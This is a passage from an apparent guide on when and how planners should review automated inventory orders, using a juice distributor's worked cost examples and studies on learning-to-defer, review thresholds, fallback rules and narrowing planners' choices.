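Language models also tend to find patterns in noise. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 100 random series of numbers and asked them to explain the regularity in each. Saying that the series was random counted as acceptable, but on average only 26.8% of answers were acceptable. The best model scored 52% and the worst scored 0%. The result probably overstates the problem, because the question implied that there was a regularity to find. However, a model in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* treated one high figure from steady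 demand as a lasting rise without being asked to find a pattern.

These models are all old now, and current ones may well do better. In the tests by Bhan and colleagues, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its successors. The distributor can test any monitor with little effort by shuffling the juice's past weekly sales into random order and counting how often the monitor reports a shift.

### What happened in 2020

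The pandemic is the standard example of demand that automated planning had no data on. Alam and colleagues describe a grocery chain whose toilet paper forecasts were wrong by orders of magnitude in early 2020, while its models raised no errors. They don't name the chain or give a source, so the story is best read as an illustration.

Such a system could go wrong twice, first by ordering too little and then by ordering too much. Suppose weekly demand for toilet paper jumps from 50 cases to 250 for four weeks, then drops to 20 because households have stocked up. A forecast that uses exponential smoothing to close a fifth of the gap each week starts far too low. By the end of the fourth week it has reached 168, so the software orders 168 cases a week just as demand drops.

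Lee measured how prediction intervals performed over the period, but for order details rather than demand. Eight models predicted entries on customer orders, such as payment terms and shipping conditions. For each entry, the software listed possible answers, and the list was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020, calibrated the lists on orders from February to July, and tested them on later ones.

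Coverage dropped by 0.1 percentage points for one model and by 77.1 for the model for payment terms. Standard measures of shift flagged all eight models, and their scores had almost no relation to how much coverage each model lost. Dependence on a single input was a better predictor of the loss. The payment terms model got 54% of its predictive weight from one input. But another model got 43% from one input and lost almost no coverage, and eight models are too few to establish how reliable this predictor is.

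The pandemic may not fully explain these failures. The worst ones involved models that relied on transaction numbers, which hardly ever repeat, so those models might have failed in an ordinary year too. Before trusting a model, even outside a crisis, the distributor should ask which input it depends on most and what would happen if that input took a new value.

Unusual periods also stay in the data after they end. The spare-parts system Venkatachalam describes marks the pandemic's shock, restrictions and recovery as separate conditions, so that its models don't treat spring 2020 as a normal spring.

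### What to do with a flagged case

Holding the order is the safest response when the data are probably wrong and someone can correct them quickly. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to hold it, since delaying the juice by a week costs about $150 in lost margin. Kazemzadeh and Naderi would hold only the affected products and let the rest go ahead, as long as any total is labelled with what it leaves out.

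The software can also fall back on a simple rule. After a lasting change in demand, the average of the last four weeks is a sensible choice. If the recent records are wrong, last year's figures for the same weeks are better. The next most accurate model may be a bad substitute. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasting models on clean data and on data with structural faults, and the models that were most accurate on clean data were among the least robust.

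Ordering a small quantity limits the loss only if leftover stock would cost more than missed sales. Suppose a new juice flavour will sell either 20 or 100 cases a week, and the first order has to last three weeks. If the distributor orders 60 cases and demand is high, it loses 240 sales, or $720. If it orders 300 and demand is low, it has 240 cases left over, which cost around $240 if they keep and $2,160 if it has to throw them away. The small order is therefore better for fresh juice, but probably not for juice that keeps.

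A small order can also cause the software to underestimate demand. If demand is high, the 60 cases will sell out in about four days. Unless the software records the date they sold out, sales of 60 over three weeks will look the same as demand of 20 a week.

Finally, the software can prompt a planner for one specific fact and then recalculate the order. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) tested a similar division of work, in which a language model collected the facts from a person and a conventional program computed the order. In simulations with a seven-day lead time, this cost about 34% less than letting a language model choose the orders. The experiment supports calculating orders with a formula, but it can't show whether working planners would have the right facts.

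For the distributor, the responses might be:

| Reason for the flag | What the software does meanwhile | Fact to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| New product | Proposes a first order sized by the cost of leftovers | Which existing product is it most like? |
| Very few sales | Keeps a fixed minimum in stock | How many customers own the machine this part fits? |
| Untried promotion | Orders for normal demand | Has the customer confirmed the dates and the price? |
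| New supplier | Uses the longer of the old and the promised lead time | What delivery date has the supplier confirmed? |
| Sales cut off by a stockout | Leaves those weeks out of the average | When did the product run out? |
| Doubtful stock count | Holds the order | How many cases are in the warehouse now? |
| Shift in demand | Uses the average of the last four weeks | What changed, and is it likely to last? |

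Someone can answer each of these questions by looking it up or making a phone call, but if asked "Is 140 cases right?" they could only guess.

A planner may only be able to guess at a case the model has little data on, because it can be just as new to her. Human input helped most with new parts in the car-parts experiments, but those merchants dealt with new parts all the time, whereas no planner in March 2020 had been through a lockdown. Planners often use the same sales record as the software, including weeks when sales were below real demand because the item was out of stock. They may also interpret that record less accurately than the software does. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) cites decades of research in which people overreacted to the latest demand figure.

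Alam and colleagues recommend human review after severe shifts, because the model's error was still 9.8% of sales after retraining, twice the normal level. Their experiment included no planners, so it provides no evidence that people would have done better. If the planner doesn't have the information the model lacks, she should say so and let the fallback rule place the order, because a number entered just to clear the flag would be recorded as if it were based on knowledge.

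## Setting review thresholds when planners have limited time

The methods for spotting unfamiliar cases can easily flag more orders than the distributor's planners can read. To choose which of these to check, the distributor needs to estimate what it gains by checking each one.

### What one review is worth

A review helps when the planner corrects a mistake. It does harm when she changes an order that was fine, and it takes up her time either way. In dollars,

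value of a review = *p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *s* × *H* − *T*

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong.
- *c* is the chance that the planner corrects it if it is wrong.
- *L* is the loss that a correction avoids.
- *s* is the chance that she spoils a sound recommendation.
- *H* is the harm if she does.
- *T* is the cost of her time.

Suppose planners correct 60% of wrong recommendations and spoil 5% of sound ones, and a ten-minute check costs $8.

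| | Routine order | Large unfamiliar order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*p*) | 2% | 15% |
| Loss if wrong (*L*) | $500 | $20,000 |
| Harm if spoiled (*H*) | $60 | $2,000 |
| Expected gain from corrections | $6 | $1,800 |
| Expected harm from spoiling | $3 | $85 |
| Planner's time (*T*) | $8 | $8 |
| Value of a review | about −$5 | about $1,700 |

The planner is equally skilled in both columns. Out of 10,000 routine orders, 200 are wrong and she corrects 120 of them. She also spoils 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so four in five of her changes make things worse. But about two thirds of her changes to the large orders are improvements. A poor record of overrides may therefore mean only that a company is showing a planner too many orders that were already right.

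Checking the routine order breaks even when its chance of error is about 3.6%, so a warning sign that doubles the chance from 2% to 4% makes the check worthwhile if someone has time to do it.

An order counts as wrong here only if someone could have known better when the software placed it. The distributor expects juice to run out in one cycle out of four. If it counted each of those stockouts as an error, it would estimate *p* at about 25% and want to review everything.

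The value of a review depends as much on the chance that the planner will correct an error as on the chance that the software made one. If the planner has little information about the large order beyond what the software uses, and would correct only 5% of errors, the value of reviewing it falls from $1,700 to $57.

### Filling the 600 places

The approvals that the distributor's register requires take up 70 of the planners' 100 weekly hours, or 420 of the 600 places for a ten-minute check. The other 19,680 orders compete for the remaining 180. In a normal week, they might look like this:

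| Group | Orders | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Harm if spoiled | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large orders in unfamiliar conditions | 40 | 15% | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,707 |
| Doubtful stock count | 60 | 30% | $600 | $60 | $98 |
| Recent shift in demand | 150 | 10% | $800 | $80 | $36 |
| New supplier or lead time | 250 | 6% | $700 | $60 | $14 |
| Everything else | 19,180 | 2% | $500 | $60 | −$5 |

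Planners should work down the list from the top. They check all 40 large orders, all 60 doubtful stock counts and 80 of the demand shifts before they run out of time, which puts the cut-off at $36. Another 320 orders go out unchecked, even though each would be worth checking.

Filling places by this ranking is best because replacing any checked order with a lower-ranked one loses money. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this result for any number of people and models, each with a fixed share of the work. With one person and one model, the person should get the cases where her advantage over the model is largest. These may not be the cases where the model does worst, since she may do just as badly on them.

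Wu and colleagues also show that a limit on capacity has the same effect as a price for using it, which economists call a shadow price. At the distributor, one more check in a normal week would bring in $36 after paying for the planner's time, so an hour of overtime at normal pay would bring in about $220. In their experiments, assigning cases by expected advantage produced fewer errors than assigning the same shares of cases at random. The proof is more useful here than the experiments, which used classification tasks with immediate feedback that are very different from purchasing.

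The cut-off moves whenever the workload or the staffing does:

| Week | Places left | What planners check | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | All large orders and stock counts, 80 of 150 demand shifts | $36 |
| One planner absent | 60 | All large orders, 20 of 60 stock counts | $98 |
| Disruption triples the exceptions | 180 | All 120 large orders, 60 of 180 stock counts | $98 |
| Both | 60 | 60 of 120 large orders | $1,707 |

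If the distributor kept the $36 cut-off during the disruption, it would send planners 750 orders when they had places for only 180. In the worst week, an extra hour of review is worth over $10,000, so the distributor should borrow anyone competent from another department. If two planners were absent, the remaining 360 places wouldn't cover the required approvals, and the distributor would have to rank those approvals as well.

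When checks take different amounts of time, the ranking should use value per minute. Six stock counts worth $98 each are a better use of an hour than one check worth $300.

Most of the expected loss comes from orders that are not worth reviewing. At a 2% error rate, the 19,180 ordinary orders lose the distributor about $192,000 a week, compared with $120,000 for the 40 large ones. Checking every ordinary order would cost about $95,000 more than it saved, so the distributor can reduce that loss only by improving the data and settings behind the orders.

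### Training a model to choose the cases

A company can train a model to decide which cases to pass to a person, instead of estimating figures for each group. This is called learning to defer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a model makes a prediction and a gate either uses it or passes the case to a person. Training minimises errors in the final answers, whether they come from the model or the person. The gate therefore has to learn where people do better than the model, which requires past cases with a human answer, a model answer and the correct answer.

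*Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) is the closest study to the distributor's problem. It used four years of purchase orders from a large maker of materials-handling equipment to train models that predict when a planner would improve the system's order, so that all other orders could go out automatically. This automated about 84% of recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation did. Automating 84% at random would keep 16% of the improvements, so the models probably kept about half. That is a good result when planners review only about a sixth of the recommendations, but it loses a large share of their improvements.

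Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a set of slides on an earlier version, gives the rule for setting the threshold. It weighs the value of an improvement against the cost of a review that improves nothing. Put in terms of a single order, with *q* for the chance that a review improves it, *G* for the gain if it does, *D* for the average damage if it doesn't and *T* for the planner's time, a review is worthwhile when

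*q* > (*D* + *T*) ÷ (*G* + *D*)

For the routine order, the average damage is 5% of $60, or $3, so *q* has to exceed 11 ÷ 503, or 2.2%. It is actually 2% × 60%, or 1.2%, which is too low. This gives the same answer as the longer formula, but a company can estimate *q* directly from past reviews without working out how often the software is wrong.

At the manufacturer in the slides, planners had been changing 3.5% of all recommendations. Among the orders a model selected for their review, they changed 5.9%, and 47% of those changes were improvements, so only about one review in 36 led to an improvement. At the distributor's costs, the improvements would just about cover the cost of the reviews.

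Most learning-to-defer methods assume that people are always available and never tire. Zhang and colleagues drop the second assumption. In their simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as she handles more cases, in one example from a peak of 100% towards 70%. The gate accounts for how many cases she has handled, and training keeps her total workload between a lower and an upper limit. The method beat earlier ones on several sets of images, but these tests used mathematical curves to represent fatigue. If a planner's chance of correcting an error dropped from 60% to 40% by late afternoon, a stock-count check would be worth $62 instead of $98. The distributor can allow for this by scheduling the most valuable checks early in the day.

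*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where the available people change and their reliability drifts. This matters when the usual buyer is on holiday. If her stand-in would correct only 20% of errors, checking the large unfamiliar order is worth about $510, still well above the cut-off. The value of checking a demand shift drops from $36 to $4, so the stand-in should skip that check.

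*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies which social media posts to send to human reviewers. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. A fixed threshold sends too many posts for review in busy periods and leaves reviewers with too little to do in quiet ones. The paper's rule instead compares the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

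In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use a rule that sends a case to an expert only if the expected penalty for a model error exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the delay it causes for later cases. Their main experiments set the penalty at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. If reviews were instant, the rule would send the expert any case that the model had less than a 75% chance of getting right. With the slower expert, that threshold is at most about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows.

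Both methods assume that the reviewer always finds the right answer. In the distributor's formula, that would mean a 100% chance of correcting a bad order and no chance of spoiling a sound one, which is far from what the field studies of planners found. A company that used either method unchanged would send its planners too many recommendations to review.

### Uncertain estimates and random checks

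If the 2% error rate for routine orders came from 50 checks that found one error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%, a range that includes the break-even point of 3.6%. If it came from 1,000 checks that found 20 errors, the range would be about 1.2% to 3.1%. That is below the break-even point, so the distributor could leave these orders unchecked with some confidence.

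Uncertain estimates also distort the top of the ranking, because some groups score highly by luck. Suppose planners have checked five orders from a new supplier and found two errors. The observed error rate is 40%, which would make the next order worth $158 to check. But five orders is a small sample, and the average error rate for new suppliers is 6%. If the distributor gives that average the weight of 50 earlier checks, three of which found errors, the estimate becomes (2 + 3) ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9%. The value of checking the next order then drops to $27, below the normal cut-off.

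Each check also improves the estimate for later orders, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, only an expert's review shows whether the model was right. After a few lucky results with one kind of case, a rule that relies on plain averages can stop sending that kind for review, so nobody discovers that the model handles it badly. Their method assumes the worst accuracy that is still consistent with the results so far. Using the worst plausible error rate for each group, a check on the group with one error in 50 is worth about $21, while a check on the group with 20 in 1,000 is worth about −$2. The less-tested group therefore gets reviewed first, although both have the same average error rate.

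The model's confidence scores need the same caution. Saketos and colleagues had language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score. The score was a fairly good guide on mathematics problems, but on medical exam questions one model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. On those questions, a rule that used the score without adjustment had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best method. Before ranking orders by a vendor's confidence score, the distributor should check a few hundred orders to see whether high scores mean fewer errors.

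Some review places should go to orders chosen at random, because planners who check only the top-ranked orders never see the 19,180 at the bottom. Suppose the distributor sets aside 18 of the 180 places. Each replaces a check worth $36 with one worth −$5, which costs about $740 a week in total. If the error rate among ordinary orders rose from 2% to 6%, weekly losses would grow by about $384,000 while the scores stayed the same. In ten weeks of random checks, planners would find six or seven errors instead of about two, which would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that the error rate had risen.

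Lykouris and Weng argue against setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for learning, because it wastes capacity when the queue is long. When their system has too little data on a type of post, it sends a post of that type to a separate priority queue, which never holds more than one. This takes less time than random checks, but it can't reveal a problem in a group with a long and reassuring record. The distributor could reasonably use both methods, and suspend the random checks in any week when the cut-off reaches $1,707.

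### How alerts get out of hand

Few published figures measure how many alerts planners receive; most count decisions or forecasts. For example, ERIM's *Human-machine interaction in order decisions* describes about 180,000 orders at an equipment manufacturer, all placed by planners who had first received a recommendation. *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008) compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals at a site where the software represented reality adequately. Planners largely ignored the proposals, and more so when the planning problem was complex. The finding is old and doesn't show that volume was the cause.

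The cost of overloading planners is easier to calculate. During the disruption, 1,500 orders are worth checking, but planners have only 30 hours, or 72 seconds per order. Suppose a 72-second glance catches 10% of errors instead of the 60% that a proper check catches. Glancing at all 1,500 orders would be worth about $30,000, whereas properly checking 180 from the top of the list would be worth about $211,000.

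Hiring can't keep up for long if alerts grow by a percentage each year. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, proves that a review load with compound growth eventually exceeds any capacity that grows linearly. Suppose the distributor's required and worthwhile checks start at 500 a week and grow by 30% a year, and each year it adds one planner who can do 120 checks a week. The load exceeds capacity in the second year. Hiring twice as fast delays this to the fifth year, and halving the growth rate instead delays it to the ninth. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore recommends limiting what enters review, so that organizations decide openly what to leave out instead of letting quality decline unnoticed.

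Many alerts are too trivial to need a person. Planning software recalculates every order when anything changes, and may report that a delivery is now due on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Nethi, a process lead at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, recommends setting tolerances so that such small changes don't produce a message. Kazemzadeh and Naderi suggest judging any threshold partly by its false alarms, and showing in the queue why each item is there. A planner who sees "stock count doubtful" instead of just a red triangle knows to phone the warehouse.

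One cause can also produce many alerts. Oracle's planning software has separate messages for late replenishments, orders at risk from a material shortage and orders with too little lead time, among others. Suppose a late container holds 60 of the distributor's items and each triggers three messages. Those 180 alerts would fill every free review slot that week, although one call to the carrier would deal with them all.

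Ranking orders one by one can also miss checks that are worth making. If 60 orders depend on one new lead time, checking each order separately is worth $14 after subtracting $8 for the planner's time, and none reaches the cut-off. But the planner can confirm the lead time once for $8, and that check is worth about $1,300 across all 60 orders. The software should therefore group orders by the supplier, shipment or setting they share before ranking them. Deloitte's *The human touch in sales and operations planning* suggests a similar approach for forecasts, with an alert when a category's total moves too far from the company's plan.

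A threshold can also miss large orders that are split into smaller ones. If anything above $5,000 needs approval, a buyer in a hurry can avoid review by turning a $9,000 order into two of $4,500. The software may have the same effect when it splits an order between two delivery dates. The distributor should add up all orders for the same item and supplier over a week before comparing them with the limit. It can also count the orders just below and just above $5,000, since a much higher count below suggests splitting.

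### When nobody answers in time

The planners have 20 review hours a day between them, enough for 120 checks, so the weekly figure of 600 is misleading if orders have to leave on Monday. The juice supplier accepts cancellations until noon on Wednesday, by which time the planners can have made 300 checks. After that, a check that would have saved $98 only wastes $8 of the planners' time. The distributor should therefore move review hours to the start of the week, sort the queue by deadline as well as value, and remove orders that nobody can change any more.

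Some requests will still go unanswered, and what the software does then makes a large difference. Suppose it recommends 300 cases of juice, 100 for normal sales and 200 for a half-price promotion that nobody has confirmed. As before, a missing case costs $3 and a leftover one $1, or $9 if the juice spoils. Holding the order for a week would lose a week's sales, which are 50 cases without the promotion and 250 with it. The expected costs are:

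| If nobody answers | Promotion 80% likely, juice keeps | Promotion 80% likely, juice spoils | Promotion 40% likely, juice spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order all 300 | $40 | $360 | $1,080 |
| Order 200 | $260 | $420 | $660 |
| Order 100 | $480 | $480 | $240 |
| Hold for a week | $630 | $630 | $390 |

Ordering the full amount is best in the first two columns, and ordering only for normal sales is best in the third. The compromise of 200 cases is never best, because it is the wrong amount whether or not the promotion happens. An amount in between can make sense when the doubt is about the size of a promotion. In general, a reduced order should be what the distributor would buy if the doubtful fact were false, rather than an arbitrary half.

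Holding orders does badly because it also stops the 100 cases that nobody doubted. It makes more sense when the supplier will accept the order a day later, or when the software has no sound quantity to fall back on, as with a first order from an unknown supplier. Another option is to repeat the last approved order, though Kazemzadeh and Naderi would limit how old a reused plan can be.

The usual rule of changing nothing when a reviewer doesn't reply can do serious harm when a discontinued part is available for the last time. If the spare parts manager is ill on the manufacturer's last day for orders, doing nothing leaves the distributor permanently without circuit boards. Ordering the 50 boards that the software recommends risks at most $3,000. The distributor should send such a request to a second person well before the deadline and, if that person doesn't reply either, let the software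 place the order. The distributor has to write this exception into the register in advance, because the register otherwise requires approval for any amount.

A good default also saves planners' time. In the third column of the table, a planner who could find out for certain whether the promotion was going ahead would save $1,080 if the software would otherwise order 300 cases, but only $240 if it would order 100. The review formula should therefore use the loss under the default that applies, and improving the default can move an order down the review list without anyone checking it.

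A drawback of defaults is that planners may learn to let difficult requests expire. The distributor should count expired requests by decision class. If most requests in a class expire, most decisions in that class are being made by default, whatever permission level the register shows.

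## Narrowing the options and designing the review

The result of each of the 600 weekly order checks depends partly on what the planner sees. Most planning systems show her one number and let her accept it or type another. A system can instead let her choose from a few acceptable actions, or block certain changes.

### Choosing from a short set

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, describe a way to build such a set. The software scores every possible action, then rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

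scaled score = (score − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

The method keeps every action whose scaled score is at least 1 − ε, so the parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much choice the person has. When ε is 0, she can take only the top-ranked action, and when ε is 1, she can take any action.

Suppose the juice supplier warns that 50 cases will arrive a week late. Losing those sales would cost the distributor $150 in margin, and its software compares four responses:

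| Action | Gain over doing nothing | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Move 50 cases from another warehouse | $110 | 1.00 |
| Buy 50 cases from a second supplier | $100 | 0.91 |
| Pay for express delivery | $60 | 0.55 |
| Do nothing | $0 | 0.00 |

The planner can choose between the other warehouse and the second supplier when ε is 0.1. Raising ε to 0.5 adds express delivery to her options.

The rescaling can give odd results when the scores are sums of money. Adding air freight, which would lose $400, would raise the score for express delivery to 0.90 and bring it into the smaller set, although express delivery is no better than before. If the four actions gained $110, $109, $108 and $107, an ε of 0.1 would leave only one of them. The distributor would do better to keep every action within a fixed amount of the best, such as $15.

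The method also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so that average results change gradually as ε changes. Otherwise, a slight increase in ε could add another action to many sets at once and change results abruptly. The gradual change lets a company search efficiently for the best value of ε. The search halves the range from 0 to 1 and tries the midpoint of each half. It then drops any part that does clearly worse than the best one, halves what remains and repeats.

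Setting ε to 0 in effect leaves the decision to the software, and setting it to 1 leaves it to the person. If the search finds the best ε, the system will therefore do at least as well on average as the software or the person alone.

### What 16,000 forest fires showed

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on a computer game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends. The researchers trained an AI to score the burning tiles, and the game faded out the ones that players couldn't choose. The 1,600 participants each played ten games with different values of ε. When ε was 1, people played without the AI's help. The AI also played alone.

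At the best setting, people with support did 29.65% better than people alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The measure counts tiles lost to fire, so people with support presumably lost about 30% fewer tiles than people alone, and the AI alone lost about 28% fewer. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the AI, and letting people choose among its best options added a little more. Values of ε between about 0.08 and 0.12 worked best. The researchers seem to have picked that range from the same games in which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate the 2% gain over the AI alone.

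The result would carry over to ordering only if two conditions held. First, the software's scores would have to be good enough to keep the right action in the set. The AI in the game learned by playing that same game, whereas ordering software has to score situations it has never seen, such as a half-price promotion. Second, planners would have to be good at choosing between actions that the software scores almost equally. The players did this with apparently no more information than the AI had, so planners who have information the software lacks, such as a customer's email, might do even better.

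Order quantities are a problem for the method because it needs separate actions, such as tiles. Ordering 90 or 110 cases of juice instead of 100 adds only about $2 to the expected cost, so a set built from the scores alone would list the quantities from 90 to 110 and give the planner nothing worth deciding. The options need to differ in something she may know about, such as whether a promotion will happen or a second supplier is reliable.

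The distributor would also struggle to find the best ε. In one example, the search used 30,000 plays drawn from the recorded games. At 600 checks a week, the distributor would need nearly a year to collect that many, and each order's outcome would take weeks to learn. It could more realistically try two or three settings on randomly chosen orders.

Finally, the gain has to exceed the cost of the planner's time. Even the best juice order has an expected cost of about $44 in missed sales and leftovers. Reducing that by 2% saves about $1, but a check costs $8. Action sets can therefore improve a check that is already worthwhile, but they don't justify checking routine orders.

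### How San Francisco chose its school hours

Letting people choose can be worth more when they care about things the software doesn't account for. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, describes how San Francisco's school district changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. Start times determine how many routes one bus can serve in a morning, so a bad timetable is expensive. They also affect parents' working hours, teachers' training and teenagers' sleep.

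Delarue had worked on a similar project in Boston, according to an article on the research from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. Boston's school committee voted unanimously for an optimised timetable, but parents and city councillors objected, and the district shelved it two weeks later.

In San Francisco, the researchers looked for plans that were good enough instead of the single best one. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut the time to calculate a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. That let them narrow the options to a few thousand good plans, which they put into a spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes for the conditions they wanted and see the best plans that met them. The chosen plan has three start times, down from as many as 18. It lets many neighbouring elementary schools finish at the same time so their teachers can train together,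 and it saves the district more than $5 million a year in transport.

In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, a majority of the elementary school parents and staff who answered seemed to approve of the changes, according to UVA Darden. But San Francisco also had a state deadline for later start times, and its pupils were studying at home when officials made the decision. Boston had neither advantage, so the comparison can't show how much the spreadsheet contributed.

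The distributor could use the same approach for decisions it makes a few times a year, such as which supplier delivers on which day. Suppose the cheapest timetable puts 14 trucks on a Friday, but the loading bay can comfortably handle only ten. The warehouse manager could tick "no more than ten trucks a day", see that the limit costs $300 a week, and judge whether it is worth paying. The approach would not suit an order of juice, because thousands of options would only waste the ten minutes she has.

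### How few options are too few

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested how narrowing people's options affects both the people and their decisions. In an online experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a low battery or strong wind. The screen always showed six actions, but people could select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. In the first nine emergencies, exactly one action would save the drone, and every group could select it.

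People with one selectable action were more accurate and faster than the others, which was almost inevitable because their only option was always right. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six options did. People spent only about ten minutes working with the system, far less than a planner who uses one all week, yet these differences grew over the ten rounds.

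Overall, the groups with two, four and six options didn't differ significantly in accuracy, autonomy or sense of meaning. One analysis suggests that people with six options did about 15 percentage points worse than people with two in the first round, but had almost caught up by the ninth. Shorter lists may therefore help new planners most.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. This is only a correlation, and people may have felt more in control because they were doing well. Faas and colleagues warn that employers could exploit the finding by offering choices that make no practical difference. For a planner, choosing between 100 and 101 cases of juice would be an example.

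### When the right action is missing

In the last emergency of the drone experiment, none of the six actions worked and every drone crashed. The researchers designed it that way, but an ordering system can also accidentally offer only options that don't work. When the juice is late, the best response may be to ask the supermarket to start its promotion a week later. The software can't offer that option if nobody has set it up to treat promotion dates as movable.

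Giving planners a short set of options can easily do more harm than good if the set sometimes omits the right action. Suppose planners who choose freely make mistakes that cost an average of $18 an order. With a short set, their mistakes cost an average of $3 an order when the set contains the right action, but $600 in the 5% of cases when it doesn't. The average loss is then 0.95 × $3 + 0.05 × $600, or about $33 an order, which is worse than the $18 they lose when choosing freely.

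The remedy is a "none of these" button that lets the planner enter another action and the fact that supports it. If planners use it in three quarters of the cases where the right action is missing, the average loss falls to about $10. If they use it in only half, the loss is about $18 and the short set brings no benefit. The button therefore has to be easy to find and quick to use. A planner who needs a manager's signature to use it will often pick the least bad option on the list instead.

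The screen should also show the planner the actions the software left out, with their estimated costs. She may notice that express delivery is missing because someone entered last year's price. If several planners choose the same action that the software doesn't consider, such as moving a promotion, the distributor should add it to the software.

A short set of options may not suit very unfamiliar orders. The software's scores determine which options the planner sees, and those scores are unreliable when the software has no data on similar promotions. For these orders, the distributor can instead give the planner one quantity for each way the uncertain fact could turn out.

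### Blocking the overrides most likely to do harm

A system can also let planners change orders except where such changes usually go wrong. The best evidence on this comes from *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä's study of an upmarket European supermarket chain. Its main analysis covers 20,787 daily decisions on packaged meat and ready meals in three stores. In each store, one employee per product group reviewed the automated system's order proposals and could change any of them.

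The supermarket staff were more likely to cut an order after a recent stockout, whereas most people would expect them to raise it, as Ben did with his juice order when he remembered a stockout. They ordered less than the system proposed in 15% of cases normally, but in 21% of cases when the item had run out in the previous week. The share of orders they increased fell from 6% to under 4%. After allowing for other differences between the items, the researchers estimate that a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6%.

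Their explanation is censorship bias, which means mistaking sales for demand when an empty shelf has limited sales. Suppose the distributor sells 30 cases of juice and runs out on Wednesday evening. A good system works out from the pace of sales that shops would have bought 50 in the full week, and orders for 50. A planner who sees only the 30 thinks the order is too large and cuts it. Staff also cut orders that were large compared with recent ones, which is called anchoring. An order's size relative to recent orders predicted cuts more strongly than stockouts did.

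The researchers estimated that an item had a 0.37 probability of running out again if someone cut its order after a recent stockout, compared with a 0.15 probability of running out after a cut at other times. Part of that gap would exist anyway, because an item that has just run out is more likely to run out again even if nobody changes the order. In the statistical model, cutting an order raises the risk of a stockout at any time, and raises it somewhat more after a recent stockout. That additional increase is less than half the size of the recent stockout's direct effect.

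Özdemir and Tenhiälä then used data from two other stores to simulate rules for blocking cuts. Staff there had made 842 cuts, and 154 of them led to a stockout. One rule blocked cuts below the average of eight units, another blocked cuts above it, and another blocked only cuts made within a week of a stockout. The last column uses the researchers' figure that profit on a unit was 4.14 times the cost of holding it:

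| Cuts blocked | Number | Share that had led to a stockout | Change in profit from sales | Change in holding costs | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 549 | 20% | +0.60% | +4.10% | $0.61 |
| Large | 293 | 15% | +1.34% | +3.58% | $1.55 |
| After a recent stockout | 128 | 40% | +1.05% | +1.02% | $4.26 |

Blocking only the cuts made after a stockout worked best and required the fewest interventions. Blocking small cuts, as the forecasting research would have suggested, was the only rule that lost money.

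Even the best rule blocked 77 cuts that had not led to a stockout, and some of the employees who made them may have had good reasons. The ranking also depends on how much a stockout costs. The paper cites an estimate that a grocer's losses from annoyed customers are six times the lost profit. With that estimate, the same calculation would show the largest total gain from blocking large cuts. A simulation can't show how staff would react to a block. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to pass on an AI's decisions and began to manipulate the data they entered to influence the result. A planner who can't cut the juice order could similarly lower the forecast or record stock that doesn't exist.

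The distributor might therefore do better to warn planners than to block their changes. If a planner cuts the juice order after a stockout, the software can show her that the 30 cases were sold before the shelf emptied and that it estimates demand at 50. It can then prompt her to enter what has changed. If she enters that a customer has closed three shops, the cut goes through. The researchers suggest such alerts but didn't test them.

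### Trusting the software too much or too little

People can accept a system's output without checking it enough (automation bias) or reject output that is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). A review process that guards against only one of these can easily make the other worse.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The tendency is far from universal. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. But according to Özdemir and Tenhiälä, studies find the aversion stronger among practitioners than among students, so it may be a problem in planning departments.

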